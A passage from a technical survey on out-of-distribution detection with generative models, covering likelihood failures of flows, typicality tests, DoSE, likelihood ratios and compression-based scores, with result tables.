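Kirichenko and colleagues looked for the answer in the coupling layers. The network can make y_b small by choosing t so that −t is close to x_b, which means predicting the hidden part of the image from the visible part. When the predictions are accurate, the scale exp(s) can be large, which increases the volume term, while the noise values stay small enough to be probable.

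The size of the effect follows from a simplified case in which one layer produces the final noise. If the prediction errors have standard deviation e, each hidden value contributes on average

−½ e² exp(2s) + s

to the log-likelihood, apart from a constant. The best scale is exp(s) = 1/e, and the contribution is then −½ − log e. Halving the prediction error therefore adds one bit for every hidden value. By this measure, the advantage of house numbers corresponds to prediction errors slightly less than half as large as those on CIFAR-10.

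The same reasoning explains why fixing the volume term didn't help. If the layer can't change its scale, smaller errors produce smaller noise values, which have a higher density under the Gaussian. The advantage moves from the volume term to the noise term.

Flows for images commonly hide every second pixel in a checkerboard pattern, so each hidden pixel has visible neighbours on all sides. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours in any photograph or drawing, so a network that has learned to use this on clothes can also use it on digits. Kirichenko and colleagues plotted how a small RealNVP trained on FashionMNIST predicted the hidden pixels of MNIST digits. The predictions were accurate, and the scales were largest in the background and other large areas of one colour, where prediction is easiest. House numbers contain more such areas than CIFAR-10 photographs, and a plain grey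 image is entirely one colour.

This also explains the effect of faint noise. If the prediction errors in a flat area have a standard deviation of half a brightness level, noise of 1.6 levels more than triples them and adds about 1.8 bits per value. In a textured area with errors of 5 levels, the same noise adds less than 0.1 bits. The pixel variance hardly changes in either case.

The noise vectors show how little the flow depends on what an image depicts. If a flow trained on clothes receives a digit, its output should look like random noise, but the digit's outline is still recognisable. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) also found that continuous flows, which transform an image gradually instead of in separate layers, map unfamiliar images to highly atypical noise. The likelihood doesn't reflect this, so they built a detector that tests the noise directly.

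### What training leaves open

Kirichenko and colleagues proved that the training objective doesn't require a model trained on CIFAR-10 to take density away from house numbers, even though likelihoods must integrate to one and so can't rise everywhere. For any bounded density and any finite set of new images, another density has exactly the same values on the training images and arbitrarily high values on the new ones. This second density matches the first in tiny balls around the training images, small enough to contain at most half of the probability. It puts the rest in tiny balls around the new images, where the small volume makes the density high.

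Both densities have the same training loss, so which one the model learns depends on its inductive bias, the preferences built into its architecture and training method. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, flows are biased towards solutions that give high likelihood to most structured images.

Flows can separate the datasets if they are trained to. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a RealNVP to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of SVHN, and it separated the two clearly. This also worked for CIFAR-10 and CelebA, and for FashionMNIST and MNIST. But the flow trained to separate CIFAR-10 from CelebA still gave SVHN images about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10 images. As with classifiers trained on outliers, the improvement didn't extend to every other kind of image.

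### Altered layers

If accurate predictions from neighbouring pixels cause the problem, making such predictions harder should reduce it. Kirichenko and colleagues first hid the top or bottom half of the image in alternating layers, so that most hidden pixels had no visible neighbours. This was only partly effective, because the flow's first layer stored information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next layer used it to reconstruct the top. A flow trained on clothes could reconstruct digits in this way too. With this mask, new images still had a higher average likelihood, but the gap was smaller.

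They then divided the image into quarters and let each layer change one quarter using only the previous one, so that stored information had to pass through several layers before the flow could use it. In another version, they kept the usual layout but forced the signals inside each prediction network through a narrow layer of 10 to 150 values. The results depended on the dataset:

- For flows trained on FashionMNIST, both changes gave clothes a higher average likelihood than digits. Narrowing the layer lowered the likelihood of digits and left that of clothes about the same.
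- For flows trained on CelebA, both changes reduced the gap, but house numbers still had a slightly higher likelihood than faces.

In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues (2020) found further evidence by replacing Glow's convolutional networks, which process small neighbourhoods, with fully connected ones. The AUROC for FashionMNIST against MNIST rose from 0.15 to 0.81, although the new model fit the clothing images much worse, at 4.8 bits per dimension instead of 2.9. Just and Ghosal used flows with fully connected networks and no coupling layers. One type separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN perfectly, but another had an AUROC of only 0.5 on FashionMNIST against MNIST.

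Schirrmeister and colleagues also found that Glow models trained on different datasets rank images by likelihood in nearly the same order. They compared models trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and 80 Million Tiny Images, and the correlation was above 0.96 for every pair. Even models trained only on patches of 8 × 8 pixels agreed closely with those trained on whole images.

In another test, researchers split images into wave patterns and combined the strengths of the waves in one image with their positions in another. To a person, the combined image looks like the one that supplied the positions. The model's likelihood for the combined image had a correlation above 0.8 with its likelihood for the image that supplied the strengths, and below 0.05 with its likelihood for the image that supplied the positions.

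Glow sets aside part of its noise vector at each of three stages, and the last stage encodes the larger shapes. Schirrmeister and colleagues used only that stage's contribution to the likelihood, which raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.088 to 0.929. Against CIFAR-100, whose photographs differ from CIFAR-10's only in their subjects, the AUROC rose from 0.517 to just 0.600.

### Flows trained on features instead of pixels

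Kirichenko and colleagues also kept the flow but replaced its pixel inputs with the 1,792 internal features that EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, computes from each image. These features describe what an image depicts more than its local texture.

| Trained on | New images | AUROC, pixels | AUROC, features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.060 | 0.733 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.560 | 1.000 |
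| CelebA | SVHN | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 1.000 |

The features still have many dimensions, so high dimensionality can't be the whole reason the flow failed on pixels. But with these features, the flow also benefits from what EfficientNet had learned, from more than a million labelled photographs, about which differences between images matter. Even so, the CIFAR-10 model remained far from reliable at detecting house numbers.

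Reversals are uncommon in ordinary tables of measurements, which have no neighbouring pixels. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested a flow on 47 such datasets. Its average AUROC was 0.858, the highest of 14 methods. They counted a reversal only if most of the other methods did clearly better on the same data, which excluded datasets where nearly every method failed. They attribute the rarity of reversals to tables having fewer dimensions than images, usually below 100, and weaker correlation between values, which agrees with Kirichenko and colleagues' explanation.

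### The same preference without coupling layers

Coupling layers can't be the full explanation, because PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders have none. But a PixelCNN also predicts pixels using their neighbours above and to the left, so a similar mechanism is plausible there. Lu and colleagues found that a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, also gives simple images a higher density. Its ranking of CIFAR-10 images correlated at 0.89 with that of PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN.

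Lu and colleagues also trained models on a single image, the CIFAR-10 training image with the lowest likelihood, which is full of detail. The resulting Glow still ranked simple images highest, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.89 with that of a Glow trained on the whole dataset. For iGPT, a transformer that predicts images pixel by pixel, the correlation was about 0.95. PixelCNN++ was an exception, at 0.13, but its preference for simple images returned when it was trained on the most complex tenth of the images. Before any training, Glow's ranking had a correlation of 0.48 with its final one, while the rankings of iGPT and PixelCNN++ had almost none. The preference is partly built into Glow's architecture, but in the other two models it arises during training. Lu and colleagues leave open why it arises in such different models.

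Better density models aren't necessarily better at detecting images from other datasets. Li and colleagues trained RealNVP flows of different sizes on CelebA, and the flows that assigned higher likelihoods to faces were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images. When Just and Ghosal enlarged a flow trained on FashionMNIST, its average log-likelihood on test images of clothes rose from 613 to 1,749, but its AUROC for detecting MNIST digits fell from 0.918 to 0.735.

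## Testing whether an input is typical

Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gives images of house numbers a higher likelihood than its own training images, but it never generates samples that look like house numbers. A model trained on FashionMNIST gave an all-black image the highest likelihood of any input tested, though it never generates black images. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) took this as a sign that the inputs a model gives the highest likelihood can lie outside its typical set, the region that nearly all of its samples come from. They proposed flagging an input if its likelihood is well above or well below the model's average.

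### Density and probability in 3,072 dimensions

Take a standard Gaussian with 3,072 independent values, as many as in a CIFAR-10 image. At distance r from the centre, its log-density is

−(3,072/2) log(2π) − r²/2,

which is highest at the centre. For a random sample, r² is the sum of 3,072 squared normal values that average 1 each. It therefore averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of 78. Nearly all samples lie within about two units of radius 55.4, the square root of 3,072, in a thin shell called the Gaussian annulus.

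The log-density at the centre is 1,536 nats higher than in this shell, or 0.72 bits per dimension. The log-density of samples has a standard deviation of 39 nats, so the centre is 39 standard deviations above the average. The chance that a sample falls within 50 units of the centre is less than one in a trillion.

Samples almost never fall near the centre because there is so little volume there. At half the typical radius, the density is 2^1,662 times higher, but a shell of the same thickness has 2^3,071 times less volume. A sample is therefore 2^1,409 times less likely to fall in the inner shell than in the one at the typical radius.

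Formally, an input x is in the typical set if

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε,

where H is the model's entropy, the average of −log p over its samples, and ε is a small tolerance. For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, the condition becomes ½|d − r²| ≤ ε, which describes the shell. For a batch of inputs, the average of −log p(x) over the batch replaces the single value. A theorem of information theory guarantees that nearly all sufficiently large batches from the model meet this condition.

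The theorem gives no such guarantee for a single input. It works for one sample from the Gaussian because the log-density is a sum of thousands of independent terms, whose variations largely cancel. Pixels in an image, however, aren't independent. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) note in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* that known results of this kind cover only special classes of distribution, which exclude many that arise in practice.

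### Steps of the test

The test of Nalisnick and colleagues works on batches of M images, where M can be 1.

1. Average −log p(x) over the training images to estimate the entropy H.
2. Draw 50 batches of M images, with replacement, from images held out of training. Compute the distance between each batch's average −log p(x) and H.
3. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these distances.
4. Compute the same distance for a new batch and flag the batch if the distance exceeds the threshold.

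In the 2018 experiments with Glow, CIFAR-10 test images differed from the training average by 0.08 bits per dimension, and images of house numbers differed by 1.00. Bishop's rule would accept the house numbers because their likelihood is high, but this test can reject them because it uses only the size of the difference.

The first step averages over training images, although the definition of entropy calls for an average over samples from the model. The two averages would be the same if the model matched its training data perfectly. So in practice the test compares new images with the training images, not with the model's samples. Nalisnick and colleagues also tried using samples, but detection was mostly worse. For a Glow model trained on FashionMNIST, the share of flagged batches of 25 NotMNIST images (letters in printed typefaces) fell from 100% to 0%.

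An unfamiliar batch can pass the test, because the test rejects a batch only when there is strong evidence that it is unfamiliar. Nalisnick and colleagues note that in safety-critical uses, a batch should be presumed unfamiliar until there is strong evidence otherwise, and they suggest using auxiliary datasets to build such a test.

### Results by batch size

The table gives the share of batches that the test flagged. It also flagged up to 5% of familiar batches.

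| Model | Trained on | New images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow | ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Glow | FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow | FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
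| PixelCNN | FashionMNIST | MNIST | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN | FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Variational autoencoder | FashionMNIST | MNIST | 37% | 94% | 96% |
| Variational autoencoder | FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Larger batches help because the average over M images varies less, with a standard deviation proportional to 1/√M. The threshold therefore shrinks as M grows, while the gap between familiar and new images stays the same.

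An ordinary t-test for a difference in mean log-likelihood performed almost identically. With the CIFAR-10 model, it flagged 44% of SVHN batches of two and all batches of ten. So most of the improvement over Bishop's rule probably comes from averaging over a batch and rejecting high likelihoods as well as low ones, neither of which requires the theory of typical sets.

### Datasets with the same likelihoods

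The test reduces each image to its likelihood, so it can't separate two datasets whose likelihoods have the same distribution. With the CIFAR-10 model, it flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images per batch. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this to CIFAR-10 being a subset of CIFAR-100, but the two datasets share no classes. A better explanation is that the model gives them very similar likelihoods, which separate the two datasets with an AUROC of only about 0.52.

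For the PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST, the likelihoods of clothes and letters overlap almost perfectly. Larger batches don't help, because the averages are the same. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions of likelihoods instead of their averages, also flagged only 1% of batches of 25 letters. But a test that used the images together with how the log-likelihood changes with each pixel flagged every batch of ten letters. The model therefore contains information that separates letters from clothes, but the likelihood alone doesn't capture it.

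The third failure involved a Glow model trained on celebrity faces. Its likelihoods for faces, CIFAR-10 images and CIFAR-100 images all peaked at nearly the same value. The average likelihood of the CIFAR images was even closer to the training average than that of held-out faces, so any threshold that rejected the CIFAR images would also have rejected held-out faces. The likelihoods for these datasets overlapped less under PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, so the failure depends on the model as well as the data.

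### Single inputs

In *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020) criticised the batch test for assuming that the images in a batch are either all familiar or all new. In practice, a system often has to judge one input at a time. One image of a house number among 24 CIFAR-10 images shifts the batch's average by only about 0.04 bits per dimension, which is less than the difference between CIFAR-10's training and test images.

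With M = 1, the distance from the average likelihood can serve as a novelty signal for each image. *SCOPED* (2025) adopts this definition for diffusion models and calibrates the threshold on familiar data. In Morningstar and colleagues' experiments with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for house numbers rose from 0.064 with plain likelihood to 0.870 with typicality. For CelebA faces, it fell from 0.914 to 0.848.

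Bomatter and colleagues repeated the comparison with a continuous flow. Typicality raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.105 to 0.790, but lowered it for faces from 0.496 to 0.421, which is worse than guessing. This happens when the new images have about the same average likelihood as the familiar ones but vary less. For example, if both sets of log-likelihoods are normal with the same mean, and the standard deviation for the new images is half as large, a new image is farther from the mean than a familiar one in only 30% of pairs, so the AUROC is 0.30.

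A typicality test can misjudge CIFAR-10 images because they range from plain to very detailed. Among the CIFAR-10 and SVHN test images, CIFAR-10 images had both the highest and the lowest likelihoods. The typicality test ranked simple CIFAR-10 images with plain backgrounds as the least typical of all.

The same pattern occurs outside images. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) trained a continuous flow on two-second, 19-channel recordings of electrical brain activity. They altered the test recordings, for instance by removing high frequencies or reordering channels.

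| Change to the recordings | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, typicality |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies above 45 Hz removed | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| Frequencies above 30 Hz removed | 0.246 | 0.649 |
| Frequencies above 15 Hz removed | 0.016 | 0.975 |
| Two channels swapped | 0.607 | 0.521 |
| All channels shuffled | 0.823 | 0.726 |

Removing high frequencies makes a recording smoother, which raises its likelihood, just as plain areas raise the likelihood of an image. The typicality test detects this change well only when it is severe. Shuffling the channels lowers the likelihood, and the typicality test detects this less well than likelihood alone because it also flags familiar recordings with high likelihood.

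### The WAIC ensemble score

The ensemble score with which Choi and colleagues perfectly separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers can also be applied to single inputs. It is the mean log-likelihood minus the variance, and is based on the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC). Other researchers couldn't reproduce the result. Nalisnick and colleagues trained five Glow models and found that the scores of house numbers overlapped with those of CIFAR-10 images or were higher. Using Choi and colleagues' optimiser and early stopping made no difference. Morningstar and colleagues, one of whom had co-written the original paper, obtained an AUROC of 0.143 with Glow. Wang and colleagues obtained 0.14 with variational autoencoders, and Bomatter and colleagues 0.332 with continuous flows.

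The score works only if the models disagree more about new images than about familiar ones. In the original experiment the models did, but Bomatter and colleagues found that the variances for familiar and new images largely overlapped. Choi and colleagues had suggested that the likelihoods of house-number images might be very sensitive to a model's starting weights and settings. If so, the variance would depend on training details that differ between research groups, and the score would be an unreliable signal of novelty even where it worked.

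### Density-of-states estimation

Morningstar and colleagues also test for typicality, but they use several quantities at once. Their method, density-of-states estimation (DoSE), takes its name from statistical physics, where the density of states describes how many configurations of a system have a given energy. For Glow, they compute each image's log-likelihood and its two components, the noise term and the volume term. They fit a smooth one-dimensional density to the values of each quantity on the training images. A new image's score is the sum of the three log-densities, which is low if any of its values is rare among the training images.

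Separating the components can reveal differences that cancel in the likelihood. Suppose a typical face has a noise term of −4,000 and a volume term of 1,000, while a typical CIFAR-10 image has −4,500 and 1,500. Both pairs add up to −3,000, although each term differs by 500. Morningstar and colleagues explain the failure of the typicality test on the CelebA model this way. Their method, which adds the log-densities of the three quantities, raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 images from 0.634 to 0.861. It treats the quantities as independent, although the likelihood is the sum of the other two. A version that considered them jointly reached 0.949.

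With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.973 for house numbers and 0.976 for faces, but only 0.569 for CIFAR-100 and 0.533 for upside-down CIFAR-10 images. The three quantities are therefore poor indicators of what an image depicts.

The improvement was smaller in Bomatter and colleagues' continuous flows. For the CIFAR-10 model, DoSE had an AUROC of 0.802 on house numbers and 0.432 on faces, only slightly better than typicality. For CIFAR-10 images shown to the CelebA model, DoSE had an AUROC of 0.717, slightly below the 0.728 of plain likelihood. The difference may be due to the type of model or to how the images were prepared. Bomatter and colleagues cite a detector whose AUROC on CIFAR-10 against CelebA fell from 0.999 to 0.502 when researchers shrank the faces instead of enlarging the CIFAR-10 images, because enlarging had introduced a blur that gave those images away.

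### Testing noise vectors and prediction errors

A flow maps images to Gaussian noise, so another test of typicality is whether the noise vector lies near the shell of radius 55.4. Choi and colleagues found that Glow did not place even familiar images there. The average radii for CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA ranged from 42 to 54. Distance from the shell gave an AUROC of 0.744 for SVHN but only 0.229 for CelebA. Nalisnick and colleagues tested a batch version on FashionMNIST, with a threshold set on held-out data. It flagged at least 96% of letter batches but no digit batches, even with 25 images per batch.

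The length of a vector is also a crude summary. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty* (Osada, Takahashi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a five-dimensional vector with one entry of √5 and zeros elsewhere, which has a typical length. The entry of √5 is only mildly unusual, since a normal value at least that far from zero occurs in about 2.5% of draws. In 3,072 dimensions, the equivalent vector has one entry of 55.4, which would practically never occur, but the vector still passes the test.

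Wang and colleagues therefore tested for patterns in a sequence of values instead of measuring its length. The test subtracts an autoregressive model's predictions from the pixel values and rescales the errors. For familiar images and an accurate model, the errors should be white noise, meaning that they are uncorrelated. For a new image, the model leaves some structure unexplained, such as the outline of a face, and nearby errors remain correlated. The test statistic is

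Q = d Σ ρ_l²,

where d is the number of values and ρ_l is the correlation between errors l places apart. With 3,072 values, a correlation of 0.1 at a single distance adds about 31 to Q, compared with about 1 for pure noise. Wang and colleagues used only distances that correspond to vertical steps in the image, because the others mostly added noise.

The table compares this test with a two-sided likelihood test, which measures how far an image's likelihood is from the median for familiar images. The first three AUROC columns use deep autoregressive models, and the last uses a linear formula to predict each pixel.

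| Trained on | New images | Likelihood | Two-sided likelihood | White noise | White noise, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Tiny ImageNet | SVHN | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

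The linear version beat the deep one on five of the six pairs, although it can't represent what an image shows. Wang and colleagues concluded that such pairs of datasets differ mostly in low-level statistics, so they are a poor measure of whether a detector responds to content. They removed the CIFAR-100 classes that resemble CIFAR-10 classes and used the remaining images as new inputs. The AUROC was 0.58 with the deep model and 0.60 with the linear one. It rose to 0.84 when they subtracted a variational autoencoder's reconstruction from each image and tested what was left. On artificial images chosen to have similar backgrounds, their test no longer consistently beat plain likelihood.

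Bomatter and colleagues used a similar idea in a detector that tests the noise directly. The 3,072 values in a familiar image's noise vector should look like independent draws from one normal distribution, so a single image gives thousands of draws to test. The detector measures how far the values depart from a normal distribution and how strongly they correlate, then uses the more unusual of the two results. On the CIFAR-10 model, its AUROC was 0.946 for house numbers and 0.671 for faces. It gave false alarms on CIFAR-10 images with large plain backgrounds, because the flow failed to turn these areas into normally distributed noise.

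### Larger batches and imperfect models

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan, 2026) presents a batch test that uses a probabilistic circuit, a generative model that combines simple distributions through sums and products. Each node of the circuit is itself a distribution over some of the input values, so the test can use more than the likelihood of the whole input. It averages the likelihood at each of many nodes over the batch and measures how far these averages are from the ones the model predicts. The circuit's structure makes it possible to calculate the predicted averages and their random variation exactly, so the test needs no held-out data to set its threshold.

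Bhumika K and colleagues tested the method on five tabular datasets, such as census records. Each experiment had one familiar class and one new class. They set the thresholds to give a 5% false alarm rate on data generated by the model.

| Batch size | Detected, circuit test | Detected, typicality | False alarms on real data, circuit test | False alarms on real data, typicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
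| 1 | 4.0% | 11.9% | 3.7% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 71.6% | 35.2% | 6.5% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 98.7% | 60.8% | 8.6% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 85.1% | 17.8% | 75.3% |

The circuit test detects far more batches of ten or more inputs, but its detection rate on single inputs is only slightly above its false alarm rate.

False alarms increase with batch size because a large batch also reveals the model's errors. Morningstar and colleagues proved a bound that separates the two effects. The chance that a familiar batch's average −log p(x) lies more than ε from the true entropy of the data is at most

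(KL² + V/M) / ε²,

where KL is the divergence between the data and the model, and V is the variance of the log-likelihood. A larger M reduces the second term but not the first. On MNIST at its full resolution of 28 × 28 pixels, which is harder to model than the tables, the circuit test gave false alarms on 82.3% of familiar batches of 1,000.

The comparison puts the typicality test at a disadvantage. Bhumika K and colleagues estimated the test's average from the model's own samples, which Nalisnick and colleagues had found to work worse than using training data. The original test also sets its threshold on real held-out data, which compensates for some of the model's error.

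## Likelihood ratios, from bacterial genomes to images

A typicality test usually relies on a single model's likelihood. A likelihood ratio divides that likelihood by the likelihood under a second model, so anything that raises both by the same factor cancels. Ren, Liu and colleagues developed such a score for deep generative models in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), while working on identifying bacteria from DNA.

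### Bacteria that nobody has discovered yet

Diagnosing an infection such as sepsis depends on identifying the bacteria in the patient's blood. A classifier can do this from short stretches of DNA, but only if the bacteria belong to a group in its training set. An estimated 60% to 80% of bacterial sequences come from bacteria that are still unknown, so a classifier in use would constantly receive such sequences and assign each one to a known group.

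To imitate this situation, Ren and colleagues built a test set that divides bacteria by year of discovery. The familiar classes are 10 genera (groups of related species) discovered before 2011, including *Escherichia*, *Salmonella* and *Staphylococcus*. They used 60 genera discovered from 2011 to 2015 for tuning and another 60 discovered from 2016 onwards for the final test. Each input is a sequence of 250 DNA bases (A, C, G or T), a common length for current sequencing machines.

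The generative model was an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time, trained to predict the next letter. It was right 45% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. But its likelihood hardly separated new bacteria from familiar ones, with an AUROC of 0.626.

The likelihood depended heavily on GC-content, the share of letters that are G or C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria. Suppose a model has learned only that 60% of the letters in its training data are G or C. It gives G and C a probability of 0.3 each, and A and T 0.2 each. A 250-letter sequence with 70% G and C then has a log-likelihood 29 bits higher than one with 50%, whatever the order of the letters. An unknown bacterium can therefore get a high likelihood without having any of the patterns typical of the known ones.

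### Subtracting a background model

Ren and colleagues treat each input x as a background part x_B, which follows general statistics such as GC-content, and a distinctive part x_S, which contains patterns specific to the training data. If the two parts are independent, then

log p(x) = log p(x_B) + log p(x_S).

Nobody knows which letters or pixels belong to which part, so the second term can't be computed directly. Instead, Ren and colleagues train a second model, p₀, that is meant to capture only the background, and subtract its log-likelihood:

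log p(x) − log p₀(x) = [log p(x_B) − log p₀(x_B)] + [log p(x_S) − log p₀(x_S)].

The method assumes that both models describe the background equally well, so the first bracket is close to zero. It also assumes that the main model is more sharply concentrated on the distinctive patterns of the training data, so the second bracket is large for familiar inputs. A low score then marks an input as new.

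The background model has the same architecture as the main one but learns from damaged copies of the training data. Each letter or pixel value is replaced by a different one, chosen at random, with probability μ (the mutation rate). At a rate of 0.1, a sequence that is 70% G and C becomes about 67% G and C on average, but a pattern of ten letters survives intact only 35% of the time. The damage disrupts patterns much more than it changes the overall composition. A penalty on large weights can also keep the background model from learning details.

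The first assumption is less accurate for images. At a rate of 0.3, nearly a third of the black pixels around a piece of clothing take random values, so a background model trained on such images can't predict black as confidently as the main model does.

An autoregressive model's log-likelihood is a sum over positions, so the log-likelihood ratio between two models is too. Positions that both models predict equally well add nothing to it. The invented figures below illustrate this for 784-pixel images, using negative log-likelihoods in bits.

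| Image | Background pixels | Other pixels | Main model | Background model | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 400 at 0.1 bits in both models | 384 at 5 bits (main) or 6 | 1,960 | 2,344 | 384 |
| Digit | 650 at 0.1 bits in both models | 134 at 6 bits in both models | 869 | 869 | 0 |

The digit has a much higher likelihood than the shirt because most of its image is black, but the shirt has the higher ratio. Likewise, in the experiments, the log ratios of digits clustered around zero, while those of clothes were mostly positive.

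### Results before and after

The table gives the AUROC for plain likelihood and for the ratio with and without the weight penalty. The last column shows an ensemble of 20 classifiers, which needs labelled training data, unlike the ratio.

| Trained on | New inputs | Likelihood | Ratio | Ratio with weight penalty | Classifier ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known bacteria | Bacteria discovered later | 0.626 | 0.732 | 0.755 | 0.695 |
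| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.089 | 0.973 | 0.994 | 0.857 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.095 | 0.931 | 0.930 | 0.946 |

The score of 0.089 for clothes is worse than guessing because, when a clothing image is paired with a digit image, the digit has the higher likelihood in 91% of pairs. An image's likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of black pixels, and digit images have more black pixels. Rejecting high likelihoods instead of low ones would give 0.911 here, but that rule would also accept random noise. The WAIC ensemble score, which Ren and colleagues included for comparison, reached only 0.221.

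On bacterial genomes, the likelihood ratio clearly improved on plain likelihood but still made many errors. With a threshold that classified 80% of one group correctly, it misclassified 47% of the other, down from 66% for plain likelihood.

Detection was generally better for genera genetically distant from all the known ones. For the two closest relatives of known bacteria, *Leclercia* and *Lelliottia*, the likelihood ratio had AUROCs of 0.514 and 0.535, little better than guessing. The classifier ensemble reached 0.807 and 0.866 on these two, although it was worse on average. A plausible reason is that sequences from close relatives still have many of the known bacteria's patterns, which the randomly mutated sequences have lost. The ratio tests for this loss, whereas a classifier has to learn finer differences between related genera.

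### Choosing the mutation rate

Ren and colleagues used other OOD data to choose the mutation rate and the weight penalty. They used bacteria discovered from 2011 to 2015 for genomes, NotMNIST letters for clothes, and greyscale versions of CIFAR-10's own images for CIFAR-10. None of these data appeared in the final tests, but the method still depended on having OOD examples.

Depending on the mutation rate and penalty, the AUROC on the tuning genomes ranged from 0.551 to 0.775. It was lowest with a mutation rate of 0.01 and no penalty, because the background model was then nearly a copy of the main one. For distinguishing images of clothes from images of letters, the AUROC ranged from 0.358 to 0.798.

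They also tuned the settings without real OOD data, using clothing images with 2% of their pixels mutated instead. The resulting background model detected digits with an AUROC of 0.958, and they concluded that the settings are easy to tune. However, in their test on letters, the same settings scored 0.414, which is worse than guessing. Tuning on the mutated images did not reveal this problem.

### An image compressor as the background model

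*Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) proposed a background model that needs no training and is meant to correct for the high likelihoods that generative models give simple images. When Serrà and colleagues replaced blocks of pixels in a noise image with their average, the image's likelihood under Glow rose steadily as the blocks grew.

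They measured each image's complexity by its file size after compression with a lossless format such as PNG. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was −0.90 or stronger. Compressed size alone separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 about as badly as Glow's likelihood did, with an AUROC of 0.077 compared with 0.083 for Glow.

Their score subtracts the compressed size from the negative log-likelihood, both in bits per dimension:

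S(x) = −log₂ p(x) / D − L(x),

where L(x) is the number of bits in the compressed file divided by the number of input values, D. A high score marks an image as new.

This score is a likelihood ratio because a compressor implies a probability model. There are only 2^n strings of n bits, so a compressor can shrink only a few images to short files. An image that compresses to n bits has a probability of 2^(−n) under the implied model, up to a constant. The score therefore compares a model specialised in the training data with a general model for images of all kinds.

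In the example below, the model's figures are the averages that Nalisnick and colleagues measured with Glow, and the compressor's figures are invented.

| Image | Model, bits per dimension | Compressor, bits per dimension (invented) | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3.46 | 4.60 | −1.14 |
| House number | 2.39 | 3.00 | −0.61 |
| Plain grey image | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.54 |

The photograph looks the most unusual of the three images by likelihood alone but the least unusual by S, because the specialised model saves the most bits on it compared with the compressor. A threshold of zero, where the model and the compressor use the same number of bits, would flag only the grey image. Serrà and colleagues mention this threshold as an option, but in their tests they use S only to rank images.

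The results below are for models trained on CIFAR-10, with the compression format FLIF.

| New images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, S | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain colours | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
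| Tiny ImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The score works well when the new images are simpler than the training images, but poorly on other varied photographs. With PixelCNN++, it is barely better than chance on CIFAR-100 and worse than plain likelihood on Tiny ImageNet. The 0.736 for Glow on CIFAR-100 probably overstates how well the score recognises new content, because Serrà and colleagues compared new images with the model's own training images, and by that comparison CIFAR-10's test images also look somewhat new, at 0.618.

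The choice of compressor can determine the result. For Glow trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, the AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, JPEG2000 was the best of the three, at 0.974, and PNG the worst, at 0.787. The method has no settings to tune apart from the compressor.

### Other comparison models

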